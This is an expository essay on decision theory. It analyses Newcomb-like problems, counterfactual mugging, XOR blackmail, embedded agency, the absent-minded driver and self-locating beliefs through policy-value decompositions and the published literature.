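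| Problem | Best policy's choice | Its value, and that of the alternative | EDT | CDT | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take only the opaque box | $990,000; $11,000 | accepts | rejects | local payoffs |
| Transparent Newcomb | leave the small box on seeing the large one full | $990,010; $11,000 | rejects | rejects | fixed chances |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay the $10 when asked | $45; $0 | rejects | rejects | local payoffs, at the observation "not asked" |
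| XOR blackmail | refuse to pay on getting the letter | −$10,000; −$10,990 | rejects | accepts | fixed chances, and through it local payoffs |

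## The argument that the agent is dealing with a model of itself

In all four problems, a predictor works out what the agent would do and uses the answer to decide what she will find or be paid. A possible general explanation is that EDT and CDT reject the best policy's choice because the agent is part of the world she acts on, and something else in that world is a model of her. Demski and Garrabrant come close to this view when they observe that the cases that go wrong seem to involve another part of the environment that behaves like the agent, such as a very similar agent or a good enough simulation. Emmy, their embedded agent, may share her world with several "approximately you-shaped pieces".

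They leave this as an observation. The argument below is a reconstruction that draws its steps from several works:

1. *Agreement*: If a policy affects the world only through the agent's present act, then updating and choosing the best act carries out a best policy.
2. *Another route*: So whenever EDT or CDT rejects the best policy's choice, something besides the present act depends on the policy.
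3. *Tracking*: Nothing depends reliably on a policy in this way unless it computes the policy or tracks it.
4. *Embedding*: Only an agent that is part of its environment can have its policy computed or tracked there.

It follows that whenever EDT or CDT rejects the best policy's choice, an embedded agent is dealing with a model of itself.

The agreement premise restates the theorem about fixed chances, local payoffs and no repeats, and the premise about another route is meant to follow from it. The tracking premise is closest to a claim in Nate Soares's essay *Newcomblike problems are the norm*. He writes that Newcomblike problems occur when knowledge of an agent's decision "leaks into the environment" and a different decision would have leaked different information. The embedding premise comes from Everitt and colleagues' definition of a dualistic agent as one whose environment has no information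 about it except its actions.

The conclusion gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for rejecting the best policy's choice. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor models an EDT agent just as well as a CDT agent, but only the CDT agent rejects the best policy's choice by taking both boxes.

### The environment as a program that calls the policy

To test the premises, we need an exact account of what it means for something to depend on a policy. Abram Demski suggests a starting point in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill. Demski thinks every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction".

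A computer program can serve as the construction. It takes a policy π as its input and returns a utility. Along the way it may call π as often as it likes, which means handing it an observation and getting back an action, but it may not read π's code. V(π) is the program's average output over its random draws. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor looks like this:

```
forecast = π(two boxes)
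opaque box = $1,000,000 if forecast is "one-box", otherwise $0
act = π(two boxes)
return the money that the act collects
```

The program for the umbrella problem draws the weather and a forecast, then calls π once to find out whether the person takes an umbrella. Newcomb's problem needs a second call, which is the model of the agent. Each run of counterfactual mugging makes only one call. If the coin lands heads, the program calls π on the observation "asked" and takes $10 from the agent if she pays. If it lands tails, the program calls π on the same observation, although nobody has asked her for anything, and uses the answer to decide whether she gets $100. In XOR blackmail, the program calls π on "letter" to decide whether to send the letter, and if it does, it calls π again to get the agent's act.

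*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a blog post about functional decision theory (FDT), calls the predictor in Newcomb's problem "straight" because it forecasts what the agent will do. A "counterfactual" predictor works out what she would do in a situation that may never arise. In the program, the two differ in which observation the forecasting call uses. The agent in Newcomb's problem is certain to see the two boxes, but in the other three problems she may never be asked, get the letter or see the large box full.

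Some problem descriptions cannot be written as a program. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of transparent Newcomb in which the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to leave the small one, without specifying what she will have seen. If her policy is to leave the small box if and only if the large one is empty, any forecast about her will be wrong. A program would need her action to decide what to show her, but could only get that action by first showing her something. They avoid this circle by making forecasts depend on the agent's decision rule rather than her decision. A program can do this by calling π on the observation "full", because π returns an action for that observation whether or not it occurs.

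Demski and Garrabrant warn that in this setup, whoever writes the program has already separated the agent from the world and specified where she fits into it, which they consider most of the work. An agent inside the world cannot observe the function that connects her policy to her payoff. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, a short post, makes a similar distinction. On the external view, to which V(π) belongs, an analyst puts various agents into a problem and compares how they do. On the embedded view, an agent who knows her own algorithm has to treat her decision theory as a fact about the world as well as a method for evaluating her options.

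### Effects through the act and through the model

The program lets us separate the two ways in which a policy can matter. Let V(x, y) be its average output when it uses policy x in the calls that produce the agent's acts and policy y in the calls that produce forecasts. An agent who really follows π gets V(π, π). If she changes her policy from b to a, the gain is

V(a, a) − V(b, b) = [V(a, b) − V(b, b)] + [V(a, a) − V(a, b)].

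The first bracket is the effect through the act, with the forecast still based on the old policy. The second is the effect through the model, from changing the forecast to match the new policy.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a two-boxer gets $1,000. If she took one box while the predictor still expected two, she would get nothing, so the effect through the act is −$1,000. Correcting the forecast then fills the box, and the effect through the model is +$1,000,000. In counterfactual mugging, changing from refusing to paying costs $10 on heads, or $5 on average, and brings in $100 on tails, or $50 on average. With infallible predictors, the four problems come out as follows:

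| Problem | Change of policy, from b to a | V(b, b) | V(a, b) | V(a, a) | Through the act | Through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box to one-box | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse to pay | $0 | −$5 | $45 | −$5 | +$50 |
| Transparent Newcomb | on "full", take both to leave the small box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | +$999,000 |
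| XOR blackmail | pay to refuse | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | +$990 | $0 |

An agent who follows CDT holds the forecast fixed while she compares acts, so she leaves out the effect that her choice has through the model. An agent who follows EDT includes this effect in Newcomb's problem, because she expects the forecast to match whatever she does. She leaves it out in counterfactual mugging, because it occurs only if the coin lands tails, and she has ruled that out by updating on heads.

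In XOR blackmail, by contrast, the whole gain from refusing comes through the act, because an owner who pays gets the letter in 99% of cases and loses $1,000 each time. The forecast affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites, and getting a letter makes no difference to an owner who throws it away.

An owner who follows EDT nevertheless prefers to pay, because among people who get the letter, only those who refuse have termites. She mistakes this selection effect for a reason to pay the $1,000. A model of her is present, as the argument requires, but she wrongly treats it as affecting whether she has termites. An agent who follows CDT makes the opposite mistake in Newcomb's problem by ignoring the model's effect on the contents of the opaque box.

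How the gain from a policy divides between the act and the model can depend on which of them changes first. Suppose the predictor starts to treat a payer as a refuser while she goes on paying. She now gets a letter only when she has termites, so her average loss falls from $10,990 to $10,010. In this order, the change in the model saves her $980, and then refusing to pay saves another $10. The order also matters in transparent Newcomb, where a two-boxer whom the predictor took for a one-boxer would collect $1,001,000. In both problems the forecast affects how often the agent can act on the observation. In Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging the two effects add, so either order gives the same figures.

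An agent who tries out an act learns only what it does when the forecast stays the same. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent who learns by occasionally acting at random. She applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. Stealing might benefit her as a rare random act, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may see no point in punishing a one-off. But if stealing were her policy, she wouldn't get the job. She can estimate V(a, b) from her experiments, but she would need V(a, a) to know whether stealing is a good policy.

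### Graphs with a node for the policy

MacDermott and colleagues draw the same two routes in a causal graph. An ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision, the prediction and the utility, with arrows from the first two to the utility. The decision and the prediction are correlated, but neither causes the other, so a causal graph needs another node to explain the correlation, such as the agent's predisposition to take one box or two.

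Their "mechanised" graphs include such nodes by giving each variable a second node for the mechanism that sets its probabilities. For a decision, this mechanism is the decision rule, which is the agent's policy in a problem with one decision. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the policy to the decision, another from the policy to the predictor's mechanism, and a third from that mechanism to the prediction.

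An agent who follows CDT intervenes on the decision node. This cuts the arrow from the policy, so the decision carries no information about the prediction. An agent who follows EDT conditions on the decision instead. She uses it to infer something about her policy, and then about the prediction. Evaluating a whole policy means setting the policy node, which affects both the decision and the prediction.

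The graph for transparent Newcomb has one more arrow, from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she acts. Once she conditions on what she sees, her decision gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. If she instead sets the policy node without conditioning on the observation, her policy can still affect the payoff through the prediction, so she leaves the small box.

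The graph also shows why CDT's recommendation doesn't depend on the predictor moving first. *Pragmatic FDT* describes a variant in which the agent locks in her choice before Omega makes its prediction. The prediction still comes from Omega's algorithm and not from her act, so there is no arrow from the decision to the prediction, and CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

### Trackers that compute nothing

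Things much simpler than a machine running a simulation can track a policy, and so play the role of the second call to π. In a job interview that Soares describes, a candidate with a confident manner gets the job, worth $100,000, whether she then acts boldly or timidly. If she has a shy manner, acting timidly gets her nothing, and acting boldly gets her laughed at, which is worth −$10. She comes across as confident if she knows she will act boldly, and as shy if she knows she will act timidly.

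Let a be the policy of acting boldly and b the policy of acting timidly. Then V(b, b) is $0, V(a, b) is −$10 and V(a, a) is $100,000. Acting boldly costs the candidate $10 through the act and gains her $100,010 through the model. The model is her own manner. It does no computation, and it responds to her policy only because she cannot fully control her manner.

Another person's reasoning about the agent can also serve as a model of it. In a card game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true estimate. He reasons well about Alice but is in another room, so he can't see her face.

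If Alice shows low cards and hides high ones, she loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, because Bob takes a hidden card to be high. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. Hiding low cards while Bob still expected her to show them would cost her $1 every time. Switching to never showing a card therefore loses her 50 cents on average by changing what she does, but gains her 75 cents by changing what Bob expects. Once Alice has seen a low card, though, she shows it under both EDT and CDT. Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

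Everitt and colleagues think that problems structured like Newcomb's are fairly common. They mention employers who predict whether their staff can be trusted and parents who predict what their children intend. When the stakes are high, the predictions need to be only slightly better than chance for such a problem to arise.

### Predictors that rely on a crude correlate

MacAskill disputes the idea that a good predictor must have a model of the agent. He is criticising functional decision theory, whose followers one-box because the predictor runs their algorithm or something close to it. But a predictor, he points out, might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. It might know how the agent acted in the past, or it might paint the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour. Such a predictor runs nothing like her algorithm but can still beat chance,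 which is enough for a Newcomb problem. MacAskill concludes that functional decision theory recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem meant to motivate it. Demski suggested in reply that the theory's defenders could accept two-boxing in these versions. MacAskill thinks this would make the theory much less appealing, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

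We can test whether such a predictor is a model by checking whether the program calls π a second time. If the predictor fills the box by looking up the agent's nationality, there is no second call, and an English person who adopted a policy of one-boxing would still find the box empty. The prediction is correlated with what people do but doesn't depend on the policy, so two-boxing is the best policy for Scots and English alike. *Pragmatic FDT* reaches the same conclusion and adds that a Scot who keeps one-boxing overestimates the predictor's insight. A predictor that uses a record of past behaviour is harder to classify. The record depends on the agent's current policy if that policy produced her earlier acts, since a different policy would have left a different record, but not if she adopted the policy last week.

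MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory's recommendation changes abruptly for no good reason. In his example, a physical process S inside people both inclines them to one-box and causes there to be money in the box. Functional decision theory treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. If S instead works through a second person, who looks at S and puts the money in, the theory's followers would presumably one-box, because someone is making a prediction. MacAskill sees no reason why a go-between should matter so much, or why there should be a precise point at which S becomes complicated enough to count as a predictor.

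If dependence on the policy is what counts, the go-between makes no difference. S is the same whatever policy the agent adopts, so she should two-box whether or not anyone looks at it. The best policy can still change abruptly, but these jumps are harmless. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's policy correctly with probability q and otherwise goes by nationality. One-boxing then loses $1,000 through the act and gains q × $1,000,000 through the model. The best policy changes from two-boxing to one-boxing when q passes 0.1%, but the two policies are worth the same at that point, and the difference in their value grows smoothly on either side.

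### Common causes

MacAskill's process S raises a problem for the argument. Suppose half the population carries a gene, and 80% of carriers one-box but only 20% of non-carriers do. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 for carriers and nothing for anyone else. An agent does not know whether she has the gene and cannot tell from her inclinations.

If she follows EDT, she takes one-boxing as a sign that she is a carrier. She values one-boxing at 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000 and two-boxing at 0.2 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $201,000, so she one-boxes. If she follows CDT, her choice doesn't change the one-half probability she assigns to having the gene. She values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, so she takes both boxes.

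Whether EDT or CDT agrees with the best policy depends on what it means for an agent to "follow" a policy in V(π). If V(π) is the average result among people who happen to have policy π, one-boxing is best, and CDT rejects it. If V(π) is the average result of giving policy π to a random member of the population, as the program does, two-boxing is best, and EDT rejects it. Either way, one theory rejects the best policy's choice, even though nothing in the world computes or tracks the policy.

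The argument therefore cannot be right about both theories. If "depends on" includes mere correlation, the tracking premise is false, because the money in the box is correlated with the policy through a gene that no policy affects. If it covers only what would change if the agent were given a different policy, the tracking premise is almost true by definition, but EDT can then reject the best policy's choice even when the policy has no other way to affect the world. In this second sense, the argument holds for CDT, but for EDT it needs an exception for correlations that come from a common cause.

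In his essay, Soares sometimes writes as if a correlation between the leaked information and the act were enough. A reader commented that this would also cover the smoking lesion, the standard case of a gene that leads to both smoking and cancer, and that Soares has to show that the signals would change if the person's disposition did. Soares's own proviso that different decisions leak different information amounts to the same requirement. The four problems above meet it, because each predictor would have made a different forecast about an agent with a different policy.

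Even then, it matters when the agent gets the different policy. Cooper and colleagues, who use evidential probabilities to determine the best policy, note that by causal standards the best policy depends on when it is chosen and how the predictor works. If the predictor forecasts her choice from her DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing at any time after her birth. If it scans her brain on Friday, the scan reflects the policy she has by then, and giving her a new one on Monday would not change the scan.

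### Copies, and what counts as the same algorithm

An agent and her copy also have a common cause, since the same source code produces both their policies. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs of the prisoner's dilemma between twins. In one, the source code has an arrow to each twin's policy. Changing one twin's policy means changing how the code compiles on one machine, which leaves the other twin's policy the same. An agent who chose the policy with the best physical effects would therefore defect. In the other graph, changing the agent's policy means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so an arrow runs from her policy to her twin's, and she cooperates. They call this effect of one policy on the other logical causation, as opposed to physical causation.

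*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends the second way of drawing the graph, on the grounds that all instances of a function vary together, so an agent who controls the output of her algorithm also controls its output in her twin. Soares is more cautious in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*. He thinks the box in Newcomb's problem is full because the algorithm one-boxes. But the predictor examined a different instance of the algorithm from the one now choosing, so he finds it odd to say that he, the whole person, filled the box.

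MacAskill doubts that two physical processes ever run the same algorithm independently of how we interpret them. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if it means the opposite in that country. He thinks only the choice of interpretation settles which is the case, and that the same is true of whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. Looser standards would count too many things as running the algorithm. Some part of the American economy might happen to match it under a suitable mapping, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

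*Pragmatic FDT* replies that the agent needs only a mapping she can use. The two calculators match once she relabels the outputs, which is enough to predict one from the other. A mapping between her decisions and the economy is irrelevant unless she can find it and gain by acting on it, and nobody has proposed one. If she finds no usable mapping, she follows CDT. The post accepts the drawback that agents who differ in their ability to find such mappings will make different choices in the same problem.

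The argument about models often does not need a test for whether two algorithms are the same. To find out whether a forecast depends on the policy, experimenters could randomly assign policies to people before the predictor sees them and check whether its forecasts change. MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar experiment for learning the physical effects of a decision rule. This method does not help with copies, because assigning a new policy to one twin leaves the other unchanged, and they know of no experiment that would reveal logical effects, even in principle. Approximate copies are even harder to deal with. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent fully controls her exact copies and has much less control over things that merely resemble her, but they have no account of how control would decrease as the resemblance weakens. The author of the program has to stipulate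 whether a twin counts as a second call to π or as a separate program with the same history.

### What embeddedness contributes

The umbrella problem shows that being embedded is not enough to make choice and policy differ. The embedding premise is the weaker claim that being embedded is necessary, and whether that is true depends on what "embedded" means.

Suppose the maker of Alexei's video game builds a good simulation of him into the game, which uses it to predict his moves and set its prizes accordingly. Alexei still sits outside the game and touches only the controller. He is no longer a dualistic agent by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the game has information about him apart from his button presses. The premise is true under that definition, but only because the definition counts anyone the environment can track as embedded. If being embedded means living inside the environment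 and being made of the same material, Alexei is a counterexample to the premise.

Living inside the environment does make tracking more likely, since a world larger than the agent has room for copies of her. Demski and Garrabrant contrast embedded agents with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment but is uncomputable, so no environment it considers could run an exact copy of it, although one might still contain a rough predictor. An embedded agent also consists of parts that others can examine. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet such problems more often than people do, because other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code and weights.

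Embeddedness is therefore better seen as what usually makes a model of the agent possible than as the cause of the disagreement. The model is also only part of the cause, because the result depends on how the agent reasons about the predictor too. With the same predictor, an agent who follows CDT rejects the best policy's choice in Newcomb's problem, and one who follows EDT rejects it in XOR blackmail.

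Embedded agents can also go wrong when nothing outside them models them. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant use to introduce the subject, an agent chooses between keeping $5 and keeping $10. The agent is a program with access to its own code and its world's code. It searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to one sum and taking $10 leads to another. If it finds a proof in which the sum for taking $5 is higher, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

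With enough time to search for proofs, the agent takes the $5. Let P be the statement that if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The condition "the agent takes the $10" would then be false, and in logic a false condition implies anything, including that the agent gets nothing. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then one can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

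The agent in this problem follows neither EDT nor CDT as defined here, so the problem is not a counterexample to the argument. A CDT agent would set the action to "take $10" and see that it gets $10. An EDT agent certain of taking the $5 could not evaluate taking the $10. But the outcome in this problem depends only on what the agent takes, and the only model of the agent is in its own reasoning.

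## Agents that cannot tell which of their instances is choosing

The absent-minded driver is another agent whom nobody predicts. He can't tell one motorway exit from the next, so a single entry in his policy governs two of his acts, which violates the condition of no repeats. His best choice at an exit depends on where he thinks he is, and whether EDT or CDT agrees with the best policy depends on how he forms that belief. Beliefs of this kind also support a reply to Newcomb's problem, according to which the agent should suspect that she is the predictor's simulation.

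### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the absent-minded driver in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. He is sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (utility 0), and the second leads home (utility 4). If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel (utility 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

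If he can't randomise, he has two policies. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he plans to continue. He will then pass both junctions, so when he reaches one he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing only 1. He is tempted to exit, although his preferences haven't changed since he was in the bar and he always knew he would reach a junction. But if he is the sort of driver who exits for this reason, he would have exited at the first junction. He must therefore be at the first junction now, where exiting is worth 0, so he should continue.

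Randomising raises the value of his best policy but does not remove the puzzle. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each junction is worth 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

What happens on the road depends only on what the driver does, so by Everitt and colleagues' definition he is as separate from his environment as a chess program is. Apart from his present act, the only thing that depends on his policy is his act at the other junction. If that act counts as a model of him, the driver fits the claim that agents who reject the best policy's choice are dealing with models of themselves. He would then also be a counterexample to the claim that only embedded agents can face such models,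 because his forgetting is enough to make him face one.

### Two rules for self-locating belief

A *self-locating belief* is an agent's belief about which of several indistinguishable instances or moments of itself it is. If the driver follows the best policy, then in three trips he reaches the first junction three times and the second junction twice, on average. One rule matches his beliefs to these frequencies, which gives the first junction a probability of 3/5. Under this rule, the probability of being at a place is proportional to the expected number of times the agent is there, so the driver's probability for the first junction is 1/(1 + p).

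The other rule assigns a probability to each whole trip, then divides it equally among the junctions he meets on that trip. With probability 1/3 he exits at the first junction and meets only that one. With probability 2/3 he meets both. The first junction therefore gets 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3.

Both rules take their usual names from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. The rule that matches frequencies is called *thirding*, or the self-indication assumption (SIA). It gives heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because on average only one in three wakings follows heads. The rule that divides probability among whole runs of the experiment is called *double halving*. It gives heads a probability of 1/2, even after Beauty learns that this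 is her first waking.

Piccione and Rubinstein adopted thirding but also found double halving reasonable. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out an odd consequence of thirding. The driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 at a junction, because thirding gives extra weight to trips in which he meets both junctions, which are the better ones. So at a junction he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to call the trip off, though he thought the same offer fair before he set out. With double halving, the two valuations are equal.

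### Changing one choice or both

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the example contains no paradox. As Piccione and Rubinstein report the argument in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there, even though he knows that he would reason the same way at the other.

So the driver gives the first junction a probability of 3/5 and assumes that at the other junction he continues with probability 2/3. The value of exiting is

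3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If he continues from the first junction, he faces the second, where he gets 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 on average. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. The value of continuing is therefore

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the policy he chose in the bar. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry restate the conclusion that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. The repair requires thirding, because with double halving exiting would be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, and the driver would want to continue for certain.

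Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same calculation in their original paper, but they did not think it was the only reasonable one. Suppose the driver keeps the 3/5 and considers a new probability p of continuing, which will apply now and at any later junction. He then values p at

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 9/5, compared with 8/5 for staying at 2/3. So he wants to change his plan, yet a policy of continuing with probability 1/3 is worth only 1. If he changed his beliefs to fit the new policy, he would want to change the policy again. The only policy he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

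This evaluation is flawed because it changes the driver's choices but not the belief that depends on them. A driver who continues less often at both junctions reaches the second one less often, so 3/5 is no longer the right probability that he is at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves make the related point that Savage's theory requires the state of the world not to depend on the act, but whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what he does at the first.

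In their reply, they defend the evaluation with a thought experiment. At each junction, a program computes the driver's choice. He then types Y to accept it, or N to replace the program for the rest of the trip with one that continues with some fixed probability. They think a rational driver should always type Y. But if the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3, typing N is worth 9/5 and typing Y is worth 8/5.

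The offer changes the problem, though, because the replacement program lets what happens at one junction affect what the driver does at the next. A driver who types N with probability n at each junction where the program asks him gets 4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3 on average. This is highest at n = 1/4, where he gets 1.375, slightly more than the 4/3 he could get without the offer. Always typing Y is therefore no longer his best policy, so he makes no mistake in finding N attractive when he expects always to type Y.

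Piccione and Rubinstein remained unconvinced that the driver must hold his other choice fixed. They asked why he should think he would change his mind only once when he will soon be in identical circumstances. CDT and EDT disagree in roughly this way. An agent who follows CDT holds the other act fixed because the present act doesn't cause it, while one who follows EDT expects the two acts to match.

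### Which beliefs go with which theory

A bet shows why each theory needs its own rule for self-locating beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agent in Sleeping Beauty's position who can accept a bet at each waking. It pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. Always accepting wins $1.10 after heads and loses $2 after tails, for an average loss of $0.45. They point out that an agent who uses double halving and evaluates each bet separately will accept. The table adds a bet that pays $3 after heads and shows what accepting is worth to each kind of agent.

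| | $1.10 on heads, −$1 on tails | $3 on heads, −$1 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of accepting | −$0.45 | $0.50 |
| CDT with thirding | −$0.30 | $0.33 |
| EDT with double halving | −$0.45 | $0.50 |
| CDT with double halving | $0.05 | $1.00 |
| EDT with thirding | −$0.97 | −$0.33 |

After tails there are two bets. An agent who follows CDT counts only her current bet, so she counts a loss of $1 after tails, but thirding makes up for this by giving tails twice the weight of heads. An agent who follows EDT expects to accept both bets, so she counts a loss of $2, and double halving gives heads and tails equal weight. CDT with double halving gives the losses after tails too little weight and accepts the bad offer, while EDT with thirding gives them twice the weight they should have and refuses the good one.

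A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it never prefers a different act. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves that every best policy is ratifiable under CDT with thirding. The proof covers separated agents who see only their current observation and may see the same one several times. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same for decision problems with forgetting.

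The proof makes a small change to the policy, so that at one observation the agent takes some act slightly more often. The change in V(π) is the gain from taking that act on a single occasion, added up over all the occasions on which the observation is expected to occur. Those expected occurrences are the weights that thirding uses. For the driver, the slope of V(p) is 4 − 6p. Under CDT with thirding, the advantage of continuing over exiting is

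1/(1 + p) × (4 − 3p) − p/(1 + p) × 3 = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

This is the slope divided by 1 + p, the expected number of junctions. No small change to the best policy raises its value, so no single act can look better than the policy.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved a sharper version in 2022, which Cooper and colleagues restate. A policy is ratifiable exactly when the slope of V(π) is zero or negative in the direction of every action. This helps only agents who can randomise. A driver who can't randomise has no ratifiable policy, because he wants to exit if he expects to continue and wants to continue if he expects to exit.

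A comment on Taylor's post gives the corresponding result for EDT. Double halving divides a run's probability equally among the occasions on which the observation occurs. An agent who follows EDT assumes she does the same thing on all of them, so she can add their probabilities back up to the run's original probability. She therefore values an act as highly as the policy that prescribes it, provided her act doesn't affect whether the observation occurs at all. So a driver who follows EDT with double halving values p at V(p) and continues with probability 2/3.

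These pairings have become standard. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, treat EDT with double halving and CDT with thirding as two natural equilibrium concepts for forgetful agents. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the repair for the absent-minded driver to games with several players and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium under it.

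### The agent as the predictor's simulation

If a predictor forecasts an agent's choice by simulating her, and the simulation has the same observation as she does, she can't tell whether she is the agent or the simulation. Cooper and colleagues trace this idea to several writers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005 and the statistician Radford Neal in 2006. In Newcomb's problem, this uncertainty can lead an agent who follows CDT to take one box.

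Suppose the predictor runs one perfect simulation, so that the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

With these stakes, one-boxing is better whenever her probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

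In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks the real agent for $10 if the coin lands heads and simulates asking her if it lands tails. Exactly one instance of her is asked either way, so an instance that has been asked should give heads a probability of 1/2, whichever rule she uses. Paying costs $10 if she is real and earns the real agent $100 if she is simulated, so the expected gain is ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, which is also the value of the policy. EDT gives the same answer, because being asked no longer rules out tails.

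Both calculations assume that the simulated agent cares about what the real one gets. If each instance wanted money only for itself, the simulation would gain nothing by filling a box that someone else will open. The agent would then consider only the possibility that it is real, in which case one-boxing loses $1,000 and paying Omega loses $10. Taylor's theorem makes the stronger assumption that all instances share the same utility, which depends on the outcome of the whole run.

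Counting simulations as instances also makes the agent's choice match the best policy in the other two problems. If the predictor in transparent Newcomb simulates the agent in front of two full boxes, she sees full boxes at least once whatever her policy is. Suppose that she expects to leave the small box and that the simulation is perfect. If she is real, leaving it costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, leaving it means that the real agent gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If she is equally likely to be real or simulated, her expected gain from leaving the small box is $499,000.

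In XOR blackmail, EDT ordinarily recommends paying, although the best policy is to refuse. But suppose the predictor always simulates the owner reading the letter before it decides whether to send it. Some instance of her then reads the letter in every run, so reading it gives her no evidence about termites. With double halving, the probability she assigns to termites stays at 1%, so she values each option as she would have before any letter arrived, and she refuses to pay.

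Under the agreement theorem, the forecasting call to π now counts as one of the agent's own decisions. In counterfactual mugging, this satisfies all three of the theorem's conditions, as long as the real agent makes no choice after tails. In the other problems, the observation can now occur twice in a run, and the pairings of decision theory and belief rule account for the repetition.

The choice between thirding and double halving matters when the predictor is fallible. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. After tails it simulates the agent, and after heads it fills the opaque box at random, so it is right 75% of the time. The agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/3 under thirding and 1/4 under double halving. If the prize is $1,000,000, an agent who follows CDT takes one box with either probability. If the prize is only $2,500, one-boxing is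 still the best policy, with an expected payoff of $1,875 against $1,625 for two-boxing. With thirding, she values one-boxing at about $167 more than two-boxing (⅓ × $2,500 − ⅔ × $1,000), so she takes one box. With double halving, she values it at $125 less (¼ × $2,500 − ¾ × $1,000), so she takes both.

### Dependence that is not a simulation

Most predictors don't simulate the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can still recommend what the best policy prescribes if the agent adopts suitable self-locating beliefs. In their setup, the world can contain any number of *dependants*, things whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A *dependence function* F gives a dependant's probability of each action for every policy. If p is the agent's probability of one-boxing, a perfect copy one-boxes with probability F(p) = p, and a predictor that is right 75% of the time fills the box with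 probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

They begin by looking for simulations that would produce the same dependence. In their main example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must cooperate with the other or defect. Theodora makes her choice twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If she does, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise Dorothea gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

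F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

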